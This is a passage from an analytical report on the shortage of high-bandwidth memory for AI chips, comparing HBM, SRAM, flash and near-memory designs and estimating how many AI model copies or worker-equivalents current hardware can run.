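Chip designers have responded by considering less memory per chip. TrendForce expects them to consider first stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve. A gigabyte in the shorter stack costs 10 to 20% more, because fewer DRAM dies share the cost of the base die, but the same output of HBM can supply more GPUs.

A stack's bandwidth depends on its connections to the processor, and an HBM4 stack with fewer dies has just as many. With eight-die stacks, a Rubin GPU would have 192 GB instead of 288 GB but could still read memory at 19.2 TB/s. A rack would have room for about 3,000 Kimi K2.6 contexts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 4,500 now, but the same number of DRAM dies would supply one and a half times as many racks. The world's total room for contexts would hardly change, while its total bandwidth and computing speed would rise by half if chipmakers could produce the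 extra processors.

NVIDIA is reportedly testing this kind of change for Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have 1,024 GB of HBM4E, a faster successor to HBM4. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test designs with as little as 192 GB and a return to HBM4. NVIDIA may not choose the design with the least memory.

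### The cut to Rubin's bandwidth

NVIDIA has confirmed that it cut Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) quotes a company representative who called the earlier numbers preliminary targets. The final numbers reflect what the system sustains in volume production. The total bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s, and the links between GPUs became 17% slower. The rack still has 20.7 TB of memory.

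The reason seems to be that NVIDIA asked for faster memory than its suppliers could deliver. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA wanted speeds well above the HBM4 standard to keep up with AMD's MI450, but that suppliers were struggling to reach them. It also reported that the first GPUs would probably reach about 20 TB/s. The table converts each published figure into the speed required of each of a stack's 2,048 connections, assuming eight stacks per GPU.

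| Rubin version or announcement | Bandwidth per GPU | Speed per connection |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement, 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 gigabits per second |
| CES trade show, January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 gigabits per second |
| Final figure for the 72-GPU rack | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 gigabits per second |
| Final figure for the eight-GPU system | 16.3 TB/s | 7.9 gigabits per second |

The 13 TB/s figure comes from Glenn Lockwood's notes on the chip. The standard speed for HBM4 is 8 gigabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*. The rack version of Rubin is therefore still faster than the standard requires, and almost 50% faster than NVIDIA first announced.

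The smaller eight-GPU system lost more, with its total bandwidth falling from 176 to 130 TB/s, almost exactly what standard HBM4 delivers. Its memory also shrank from 2.3 to 2 TB, according to PCWPlus. NVIDIA may be putting the fastest stacks into the racks and the slower ones into this system, which would let it sell more of what its suppliers produce.

For a single copy of Llama 3 70B, the cut lowers the ceiling from 157 to 137 tokens per second. NVIDIA says that third-party benchmarks of Rubin already used the final speeds, so those results remain valid.

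### How bandwidth can grow during a shortage

Epoch AI puts growth in installed memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, but memory can still be in short supply if demand grows faster. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year.

Memory makers have also moved wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* says that SK Hynix has gone furthest. This shift allows HBM output to grow faster than total DRAM output, but phone and computer makers get less memory and pay more for it.

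Newer HBM also delivers more bandwidth per gigabyte. A GB300 and a Rubin GPU both have 288 GB, but Rubin reads it 2.4 times as fast. If NVIDIA switched from GB300 to Rubin next year and received the same number of gigabytes as this year, the bandwidth it sold would still rise 2.4-fold. The extra bandwidth offsets much of the price increase. At the 2026 average price, the GB300's memory costs about 48 cents per GB/s of bandwidth. At TrendForce's 2027 prices for HBM4, Rubin's would cost between 36 and 66 cents. The shortage therefore makes holding a context in memory much more expensive, but the cost of reading it quickly may hardly change.

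Total memory bandwidth has grown faster than total computing speed, but this doesn't show that memory is plentiful. NVIDIA can't sell a GPU without its HBM, so a shortage of HBM limits both totals. The difference in growth mostly reflects how much memory bandwidth designers give each chip. Epoch AI expects the slower-growing of the two to limit growth in the long run, and estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests.

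Those rates may already be out of date. Epoch AI published them in May 2026, with chip counts up to the end of 2025, before most of this year's shortage. A rough calculation shows how much HBM it would take to keep up the pace:

- By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. Together they hold 0.8 million TB of HBM and can read 28 million TB/s.
- They provide about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. If the same share holds for memory, all AI chips together had about 2 million TB of HBM and 69 million TB/s of bandwidth.
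- To grow 4.1-fold in 2026, total bandwidth would have to increase by another 214 million TB/s.
- That would take 7.7 million TB of new HBM in GB300 racks, or 3.2 million TB in Rubin racks.

Rubin racks began shipping in volume only in October, so the higher number is closer to what 2026 would have required. At this year's average price, 7.7 million TB would cost about $103 billion. Producers could have taken in that much, since SK Hynix alone had revenue of $78 billion from all its products in the third quarter. But nearly four times as much HBM would have to be installed in one year as in all previous years together. That looks too fast for an industry that needs years to build a factory, so growth in 2026 was probably slower than 4.1-fold.

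Growth is just as unlikely to stop completely. After a year of 4.1-fold growth, about three quarters of the installed bandwidth is less than a year old. If producers delivered only the same amount again the next year, the total would still grow by 76%.

### China and the export controls

Chinese companies face a much more severe shortage because the United States restricts their access to HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, as of August 2025 nobody could export loose HBM stacks to China, but companies could still sell processors with HBM already attached if the processors stayed below a limit on computing speed. The United States had tightened the controls on HBM in December 2024, and South Korea followed later.

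The exception for finished processors left a way around the ban. Intermediaries had memory stacks mounted in packages that counted as finished chips, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers melted the solder and removed the memory for their own use.

China is also trying to make its own HBM. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, had stockpiled foreign equipment ahead of further controls. Patel and colleagues expected it to start mass production of HBM2 in the first half of 2025 and to match Micron's capacity for making vias by the end of the year. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was working with two other companies, one to make HBM wafers and one to package them. They were still producing at research scale, and US sanctions limited the equipment they could buy.

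HBM2 dates from 2016 and is far behind the newer generations in the table above. A processor with eight HBM2 stacks would have about 64 GB of memory and 2.5 TB/s of bandwidth. Kimi K2.6 would need at least eight such processors just to hold its weights, and together they would read memory about as fast as a single Rubin GPU. Even if Huawei designed a processor that could do arithmetic very quickly, it would decode slowly with HBM2. To decode faster, Huawei has to use stockpiled or smuggled stacks, or newer domestic HBM. The number of these stacks it can get limits how many competitive chips it can build.

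More recent evidence suggests that CXMT isn't concentrating on HBM. In September 2026, analysts from the research firm TechInsights told a seminar at South Korea's parliament that CXMT's new capacity would probably go mainly into ordinary DRAM for now (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*). They expect this to push Samsung and SK Hynix further towards HBM, where they face less competition. China's expansion could then increase the supply of HBM mostly for its rivals. TechInsights expects 97% of this year's HBM demand to come from the United States.

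### How long the shortage may last

SK Hynix says the shortage of memory could last through 2030. According to *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026), its chief executive had already predicted in July, on the day the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, that the shortage would last until at least 2030. The company has an interest in this forecast, partly because customers who believe it are more likely to sign five-year contracts. Its operating profit in the third quarter was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), about 80% of its revenue, but its shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

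Forecasters with less at stake also expect a shortage in the near term. TrendForce expects HBM to remain scarce through 2027, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027. Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of TechInsights, rejects the view that the shortage will end within a few quarters, mainly because demand keeps growing and a new factory takes more than three years.

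Most of the planned factories will not increase supply before 2028. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* forecasts new plants from Micron and others in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix is speeding up construction at Yongin and Cheongju in Korea, where it will open the production halls in stages. Samsung says its additional investment in 2027 will add little to its output in 2028. The largest plan is for four factories in southwestern Korea, for which Samsung and SK Hynix have set aside 800 trillion won (about $600 billion). These factories are unlikely to produce much before 2030, because the government allows up to five years for preparing the site alone.

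TrendForce expects new factories to raise DRAM supply significantly around 2028, but price increases for ordinary DRAM may slow well before then. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm expects increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0 to 5% in each of the third and fourth quarters. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027. If ordinary DRAM becomes easier to get, producers will have more reason to move wafers to HBM.

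The industry's history is also a reason to doubt that the shortage will last until 2030. High prices have repeatedly led memory makers to build too much. As recently as early 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, and within about two years it was short of DRAM. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the current expansion could also end in overcapacity. Demand depends heavily on a few American companies, and the Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than forecast if those companies cut back.

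HBM may be less prone to gluts than ordinary memory. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* argues that the memory business is becoming less cyclical because most HBM isn't a commodity. Long contracts also give producers some protection, but the contracts let prices move within a range, and customers who no longer need the memory will try to renegotiate.

The producers' spending suggests less confidence than their forecasts do. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That is less than half of one quarter's operating profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off investment gain. A lack of finished factory space may limit how much it can usefully spend now. Samsung intends to build production halls first and install equipment only as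 demand requires, so it could slow supply growth if prices began to fall.

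## Why on-chip memory does not replace it

SRAM would avoid the HBM shortage because chip factories make it on the processor, from the same kind of transistors as the rest of the chip. It is also faster. A Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM almost eight times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its HBM. But the Rubin GPU's HBM holds 576 times as much data, and that gap is unlikely to close soon because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

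### The six-transistor cell

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge, using one transistor and one capacitor. The standard SRAM cell uses six transistors. Four form a loop of two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input, so each inverter holds the other in its current state. The other two connect the loop to the wires the chip uses to read and write the bit.

Those two access transistors must be weak enough that reading the cell doesn't flip the bit, but strong enough that writing does. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Daryl Seitzer of Synopsys, which designs SRAM for chipmakers, calls this conflict an inherent flaw of the cell. As transistors shrink, random differences between them become larger relative to their size, so the balance gets harder to keep in every one of billions of cells.

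The table shows the area of high-density SRAM cells in recent manufacturing processes from TSMC, the leading maker of advanced processors. The N3 figures come from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), the N2 figures from TSMC's *Memory*, and the N5 density from Lammers in Semiconductor Digest. The density figures account for the circuits around the cells, and those for N3 are estimates.

| Process | Cell area (square micrometres) | Density (megabits per square millimetre) |
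|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.0210 | 32 |
| N3B, the first version of N3 | 0.0199 | about 34 |
| N3E, the later version | 0.0210 | about 32 |
| N2 | 0.0210 | 38 |

By TSMC's own figure, an SRAM cell is exactly as large in N2 as in N5, though Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had given 0.0175 square micrometres for N2. TSMC reports a 10% gain in SRAM density for N2 over the previous process, but this comes largely from smaller circuits around the cells. Meanwhile, N3 fits 1.6 to 1.7 times as many transistors into the same area as N5, and TSMC reports a further gain of over 15% in chip density for N2.

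SRAM therefore takes up a growing share of any chip that moves to a newer process. WikiChip Fuse calculated that on a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, the SRAM would cover 18% of the area in TSMC's older N16 process, 22% in N5 and nearly 30% in N3. In modern AI accelerators, SRAM already covers up to 70% of the chip, according to *Topology as a Design Variable* (2026), so designers can't add much more without removing arithmetic units or making the chip larger.

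Storing the 288 GB of one Rubin GPU in SRAM at N2's density would take about 60,000 square millimetres, most of a 300-millimetre wafer. DRAM is already much denser, though it is also hard to shrink because smaller cells hold less charge and become harder to read (*NOVA*, 2026). One HBM3 die stores about four times as many bits per square millimetre as N2's SRAM, and a stack of twelve stores about 50 times as many on the same footprint.

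### A trillion weights in SRAM

Cerebras gets around the size limit of ordinary chips by making one processor out of a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM. Groq instead connected many small chips, with 230 MB each in the original design and 500 MB each in the Groq 3. NVIDIA sells the Groq 3 in LPX racks of 256 chips, which have 128 GB in total.

A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits takes up 500 GB. The table shows how much SRAM hardware that requires and how many 128,000-token contexts fit in the remaining space, assuming a cache like Kimi K2.6's.

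| Hardware | Needed for the weights | Room left | Contexts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 12 wafers | 28 GB | 6 |
| Original Groq chip | 2,174 chips | almost none | 0 |
| Groq 3 LPX | 4 racks | 12 GB | 2 |
| GB200, with HBM | 1 rack | 12.9 TB | 2,900 |

An operator would need about 305 wafers or 105 LPX racks to hold as many contexts as the one GB200 rack. Better cache compression would let the same hardware hold many more contexts. If the model's cache were as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, the twelve wafers could hold about 245 contexts and the four LPX racks about 105, compared with about 110,000 for the GB200 rack.

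Each gigabyte of SRAM also comes with a lot of computing power that the buyer may not need. Yuan and Long calculate that, per gigabyte of memory, the original Groq chip has 66 times the computing speed of an H100, and the WSE-3 about 230 times. Someone who buys these machines to store contexts is therefore paying mostly for processors.

### Measured speed

In return, a single copy runs very fast. Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system in NVIDIA's data centre with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that the system wrote 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context didn't slow it down. NVIDIA's own test on coding questions gave a median of 4,767 tokens per second.

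The result was about four times as fast as the nearest public competitor's. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) guesses that the competitor was a Cerebras machine, which would make both top systems SRAM designs.

Memory bandwidth explains only part of this speed. An LPX rack can read 38,400 TB/s from its SRAM, so reading Gemma's weights at 16 bits would take less than 2 microseconds if all the chips read at once. At the measured speed, each token took about 290 microseconds. Nearly all of that time must go to other things, such as passing results between chips and waiting for one layer to finish before starting the next.

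NVIDIA attributes much of the speed to how the chips communicate. The software schedules every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the model starts, so the chips don't have to request data from each other or wait for a free link. A chip can also start sending a result as soon as the first 320 bytes are ready. Both measures reduce the fixed delays that, in Erdil's analysis, limit top speed on GPUs more than bandwidth does.

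GPUs with HBM might get closer to these speeds if they had equally fast communication. *Serving Intelligence*, an NVIDIA talk by Sankaralingam, models 128 well-tuned GPUs with HBM3 generating 2,600 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K2. The same GPUs could instead serve about 2,600 users at 42 tokens per second each, for a total of 111,000 tokens per second. Serving one user at full speed therefore gives up about 98% of the output. These figures are calculated, and the model assumes much shorter delays than today's GPU systems have.

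Less is public about the total output of SRAM machines. ServeTheHome gives 11,000 tokens per second for one LPX rack running Gemma 4, which equals the output of three copies of the model at the measured speed. That uses well under 1% of the rack's arithmetic capacity, so an operator who cared more about total output could probably get more. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces 400,000 tokens per second with the much larger Kimi K2.6, though with contexts of only 8,000 tokens.

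The extra speed helps some tasks more than others. NVIDIA points out that writing 5,000 tokens takes 1.5 seconds at this rate and 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. But in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took about 60% of the time between a request and the final answer. Unless the tools also became faster, even a model that wrote instantly would finish such work only about 1.7 times as fast.

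### After NVIDIA's deal with Groq

NVIDIA obtained Groq's technology and most of its staff in a $20 billion deal. Former Groq engineers are suing Groq's board over the deal (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). They say it gave NVIDIA both the chip and the team that built it, and allege that the board kept billions from other shareholders.

NVIDIA presented the LPX rack at its GTC conference in spring 2026 and announced full production in August (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX enters full production* describes early adoption by specialised cloud companies. Groq, which still operates but without most of its former engineers, plans to install LPX racks. NVIDIA is also developing its own successor chip.

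The LPX seems to have displaced Rubin CPX, a processor NVIDIA had planned for prefill. daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response* says NVIDIA has effectively abandoned the CPX, and that Amazon's cloud division is combining its Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras' WSE-3. NVIDIA and Amazon are thus both adding SRAM machines to systems that already have HBM.

### Dividing the work between HBM and SRAM

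Ma and Patterson consider designs that use only SRAM insufficient for language models. When Cerebras and Groq started about a decade ago, a model could plausibly fit on the chip, but models soon outgrew the SRAM and both companies had to add external DRAM.

For a small model like Gemma 4 31B, this judgement now looks too strong, since one LPX rack can hold the weights and still have space for some long contexts. For models with a trillion weights or more, NVIDIA's own plans support it. The company offers three ways to combine LPX racks with Rubin racks:

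- **Separate prefill and decode.** The GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the LPX racks, which do all the writing. The weights and the caches of active copies must both fit in SRAM.
- **Separate attention and feed-forward layers.** The GPUs keep the caches in HBM and compute attention. The LPX racks hold the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts and most of the weights. Intermediate results cross between the racks at every full-attention layer.
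- **Separate draft model.** The LPX racks run the draft model for speculative decoding, and the GPUs run the large model. Only the draft tokens and the results of the check travel between racks.

Splitting attention from the feed-forward layers puts each kind of data where it fits best. *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that the feed-forward layers depend only on the current token, while attention needs each copy's cache. To hide communication time, the system divides the copies into small groups, so that the GPUs compute attention for one group while the LPX racks process another.

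A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6 shows when moving the weights to LPX racks helps. Suppose a Rubin rack reaches 30% of its listed bandwidth, each copy has 128,000 tokens of context, and each pass produces one token. Four LPX racks hold the weights, so the GPUs only have to read caches.

| Tokens per second for each copy | Copies on the Rubin rack alone | Copies with the weights in SRAM |
|---|---|---|
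| 35 | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| 200 | 360 | 470 |
| 500 | 75 | 190 |
| 1,000 | none | 90 |

At 35 tokens per second, four extra racks would add only about 4% more copies, because the GPUs already use nearly all their bandwidth to read caches. At 500, the extra racks would more than double the number of copies, and at 1,000 the Rubin rack alone couldn't read the weights often enough to run even one. But even with the extra racks, going from 35 to 1,000 tokens per second reduces the number of copies about 30-fold, because every cache stays in HBM.

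These upper limits leave out arithmetic and fixed delays. With the delay of 5 milliseconds per pass that Epoch AI fitted for current GPU racks, no copy could exceed 200 tokens per second at one token per pass. Reaching the speeds in the faster rows therefore also requires much quicker communication.

NVIDIA's performance curves have a similar shape. According to ServeTheHome, adding LPX racks raises speed per user by up to five times at the fast end, but total output per watt falls as more of the work moves to them. GPUs alone are still the most efficient choice for customers who can accept slower output. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also claims a 35-fold increase in output per megawatt. Given the curves, that figure probably applies only to very fast service, which would be expensive, at up to $45 per million tokens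 according to daily.dev.

### Flash stacked like HBM

Other proposals are meant to improve the memory outside the processor. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash dies beside the processor the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson compare rough figures for one stack or module of each kind.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Smallest read | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
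| HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | under 80 W | 4,096 bytes | 310 milliseconds |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 32 bytes | 29 milliseconds |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 64 bytes | 1.3 seconds |

HBF offers over ten times the capacity of HBM at the same bandwidth, but a read takes microseconds, compared with at most a tenth of a microsecond for HBM. Flash also wears out after a limited number of writes. Ma and Patterson therefore rule it out for KV caches that change with every token. They suggest using it for weights and text that changes slowly, such as a large code database that many agents consult.

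Because of its large minimum read, flash also returns more data than the GPU needs for each tile of a matrix. A GPU multiplies matrices in small square tiles, while the memory usually stores each matrix as long columns or rows. For a tile of 128 by 128 one-byte weights, the GPU needs only 128 bytes from each column, but flash returns 4,096 bytes, 32 times as much. *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that this made language models 1.6 to 6.7 times slower on average in simulations, depending on the setup.

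The proposed solution is to store the weights in 64-by-64 blocks, so that every byte in a read belongs to the tile. The system also requests data early enough to hide a 5-microsecond delay. With both changes, simulated GPUs that kept their weights in flash and their caches in HBM came within 10% of the speed of GPUs with HBM alone.

Moving the weights to flash would barely increase the number of contexts a large rack can hold. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 0.5 TB of a Rubin rack's 20.7 TB of HBM, so the space for caches would grow by only 2 or 3%. The gain would be much larger for two Rubin GPUs, which have 576 GB of HBM. They have room for 16 contexts of 128,000 tokens with the weights in HBM, and would have room for 128 with the weights in flash. This assumes that adding flash doesn't reduce the amount of HBM. In a real package, flash and HBM stacks would compete for space along the processor's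 edge.

SanDisk proposed HBF, and SK Hynix later joined its development. Ma and Patterson present it as a research direction, and Ju and colleagues tested it only in a simulator, so as of late 2026 there is little evidence of how it performs in real servers.

### Computing in or near the memory

Designers can move some of the processing to the data instead of moving data to the processor faster. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory, where small processors sit on the memory die, from processing-near-memory, where they sit on a separate die close by. They estimate that processing-in-memory provides 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of ordinary memory, and processing-near-memory 2 to 5 times.

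They still prefer processing-near-memory for data centres. Each processor on a memory die can reach only a 32 to 64 MB bank, so the software has to cut the model into thousands of pieces that hardly interact. When the processors and memory are on separate dies, the pieces can be about 1,000 times as large. Logic made with a DRAM process is also slower and less efficient, and it leaves less room for data on the die.

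Patel and Singh are more optimistic about processing-in-memory than Ma and Patterson, and consider it the most promising near-term response to the memory bottleneck. Samsung and SK Hynix have built examples, but Ma and Patterson report from experience that the software is too difficult for large models in data centres. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Patel and Singh expect processing-in-memory to work alongside GPUs and don't list it among the technologies in full production.

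Chip companies are promoting designs of this kind. In Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM*, executive Rashid Attar argues that the company's "high bandwidth compute" will be the best option for attention because only small results have to leave the memory. He concedes that SRAM can be better for feed-forward layers with few users. His argument rests mainly on the roofline rule, and it fits models like Llama 3 70B, which do only about 8 operations per byte of cache. Latent attention can do 240 operations per byte, so processors near the memory would need much more computing power to keep up with models that use it.

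### Stacking logic and memory

One way to compute near memory is to place the processor directly above or below it. The simplest version adds logic to the base die of an HBM stack. Ma and Patterson expect this design to match the bandwidth of ordinary HBM at a half to a third of the power, because the data travels a shorter distance. A custom design with more vertical connections could also raise bandwidth, but the stack is harder to cool and memory makers would have to agree on a new interface.

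The gain in speed would also be limited. In Sankaralingam's model, stacked DRAM could double or triple the speed of a single copy before delays between chips took up most of the time. More bandwidth would more directly help a provider with many long contexts, by raising the number of active copies.

Manufacturers can also stack SRAM on a processor. They can make the SRAM die with an older, cheaper process because a newer one would hardly shrink the cells. Semiconductor Engineering reports that this already makes sense for some expensive chips, but that packaging costs and heat rule out wider use for now. Building DRAM cells directly above working logic is much further from commercial use. SemiAnalysis describes a demonstration with only 4 megabits, or half a megabyte, at less than twice the density of SRAM. TSMC gave no product date.

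### Cheaper memory with lower bandwidth

A chip can also avoid HBM by using slower memory. Yuan and Long argue for decode chips with much less arithmetic capacity and a lot of ordinary DRAM, and give Skymizer's HTX-301 as an example. The largest HTX-301 card has eight chips made in an old 28-nanometre process and 512 GB of DDR5, with a total bandwidth of 819 GB/s. One card can hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits and would cost about $19,000.

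Yuan and Long say that a $28,000 Skymizer server with four smaller cards serves two users at 20 tokens per second each. Eight of these servers would serve 16 users for $224,000, compared with $350,000 for a server with eight H100s. They put the cost at $12 per million output tokens, a little over half their figure for the H100 server but about 46 times their figure for a large GPU cluster. Adding more Skymizer servers doesn't lower the cost per token, because only two users share each read of the weights.

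This design may suit a hospital or government office that wants to run a large model on site for a few people, but it wouldn't be a cheap way to run thousands of agents. The figures come from a paper that promotes the product. According to the paper, no products were shipping in this part of the market as of July 2026.

Yuan and Long consider the supply chain the HTX-301's decisive advantage, because it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. But it needs ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce. They note themselves that Apple withdrew the versions of its Mac Studio computer with 128 GB or more of memory during the 2026 memory shortage.

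## How many AI workers the hardware can run

No other memory can yet replace HBM for large models at scale, so an estimate of how many AI workers the world could run has to start from the chips that use HBM. Published estimates range from a few hundred thousand to nearly two billion workers. They cover different hardware and years, but much of the spread comes from differences in what they count.

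### Contexts, copies and worker-equivalents

"The number of AIs" can mean the number of contexts machines hold in memory, the number of copies writing at a given speed, or the number of human workers whose output the AI could match.

Memory capacity limits how many contexts the hardware can hold, while bandwidth and arithmetic limit how many copies of the model can generate tokens at once. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches what one human worker does in the same time, on tasks the AI can do. Counting worker-equivalents requires knowing how many tokens the AI uses on those tasks, which hardware specifications don't include.

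Suppose one copy of an AI writes 350 tokens per second, and ten slower copies write 35 each. The single copy produces about 30 million tokens a day, as do the ten slower copies together. If the AI needs 2 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, either setup does the work of 15 people.

Ten slow copies and one fast copy still differ in memory, speed and cost. With 128,000 tokens of context each on Kimi K2.6, the ten slow copies need 45 GB for their caches and the fast one needs 4.5 GB. A million-token job that can't be split up takes the fast copy 48 minutes and a slow copy eight hours. But the slow copies are cheaper to run. In the calibrated estimate for short requests, a GB200 rack runs either 11,700 copies at 35 tokens per second each or 400 at 350. The fast copy therefore takes up as much of the rack as 29 slow ones but generates tokens only ten times as fast as one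 of them, so each of its tokens costs 2.9 times as much.

A count of copies thus means little without a speed. The estimates below use 35 tokens per second wherever possible.

### What the world's Blackwell chips could run

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips, which belong to its Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second these racks could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and each request produced 1,000 tokens of output. The table divides these totals by 35 to get the number of copies. The last column shows how many contexts of the same length would fit in the racks' memory if each rack held one set of weights.

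| Input per request (tokens) | Output (tokens per second) | Copies writing at 35 tokens per second | Contexts that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 2.8 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 880 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 170 million |

These racks provide about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. If all other AI chips ran as many copies per unit of computing speed, the totals would be 2.5 times as high, or about 36 million copies with 128,000-token inputs. In practice, companies also need many of the chips for training and research.

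The estimate also depends on the model. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model when Epoch AI made the estimate, and it is close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 8 points higher. Epoch AI guesses from its price that GPT-5.5 is also much larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same racks could probably run fewer copies of it.

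The middle row, which implies about 3,600 copies per rack, has some support from measurement. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, NVIDIA ran about 4,100 agents on a GB300 rack with an average input of 27,000 tokens. The close match is partly luck, because the benchmark used a different model, reused saved caches and had a slightly lower speed target.

### Why 14 million copies can write when 170 million fit

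With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the racks' memory can hold twelve times as many contexts as there are copies writing at once. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that no request can reuse a saved cache, so the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens of input before it writes 1,000 tokens of output.

A whole rack takes about 0.1 seconds to process that much input. The copy then takes 29 seconds to write its reply at 35 tokens per second. One rack can therefore process prompts fast enough to keep about 290 copies writing, or 14 million across all 48,000 racks. The computation needed to process prompts sets this limit, and most of the memory is unused.

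The assumption suits a service that reads a long document once and answers one question about it, but not agents that keep returning to the same history. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from real coding sessions and found that over 95% of input tokens were already in the cache. Epoch AI calibrated its estimate with tests that use a single exchange of fixed length, which SemiAnalysis points out don't measure this reuse.

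At *TraceLab*'s ratio of 12.5 uncached input tokens per output token, a copy has to process 12,500 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes. A rack takes between 10 and 20 milliseconds to process them at the end of a long history. That is more than a tenth of the time it takes to process the full 128,000 tokens, because the model has to compare each new token with almost the entire history. At that rate, a rack can process enough input for 1,400 to 2,900 copies.

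Bandwidth then becomes the tighter limit for a provider without speculative decoding. It allows about 990 copies per rack at this context length, or 48 million on all the racks. Speculative decoding could raise the number until processing input uses all the arithmetic capacity, somewhere between 70 and 140 million copies. The true limit would be lower, because generating output also takes arithmetic.

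With a five-minute time limit, there are about 1.9 paused copies for each active one. At 48 million active copies, the racks would have to hold about 140 million contexts, which they still have room for.

For long coding work on a model like Kimi K2.6, about 50 million active copies is therefore a better estimate than 14 million. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that chips reach only 30% of their listed bandwidth. If they reached 75%, as Erdil assumed in 2025, arithmetic would again limit the number of copies.

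### Epoch AI's estimate of seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to count worker-equivalents directly. It asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do, and arrived at about 7 million. The calculation has four steps:

1. OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 44% of it for inference, or 480,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that inference used 5 to 30% of the chips' arithmetic speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ operations per day.
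2. GPT-5 probably used between 50 and 300 billion weights per token, so each token took 100 to 600 billion operations. That gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gives 20 trillion. It combined the two results into a median of 19 trillion.
3. People think at about 380 words per minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If an AI token is worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens match about 80 million workers.
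4. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how long its test tasks take people. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. By this measure, 19 trillion tokens match only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the last two results into its median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how many tokens an AI needs to do a day's work, which depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for a translation than a person would at thinking speed.

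Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing capacity by the estimated capacity of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's hardware would match only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's method replaces the guess about the brain's capacity with a guess about how much work gets done per token.

### What the estimate leaves out

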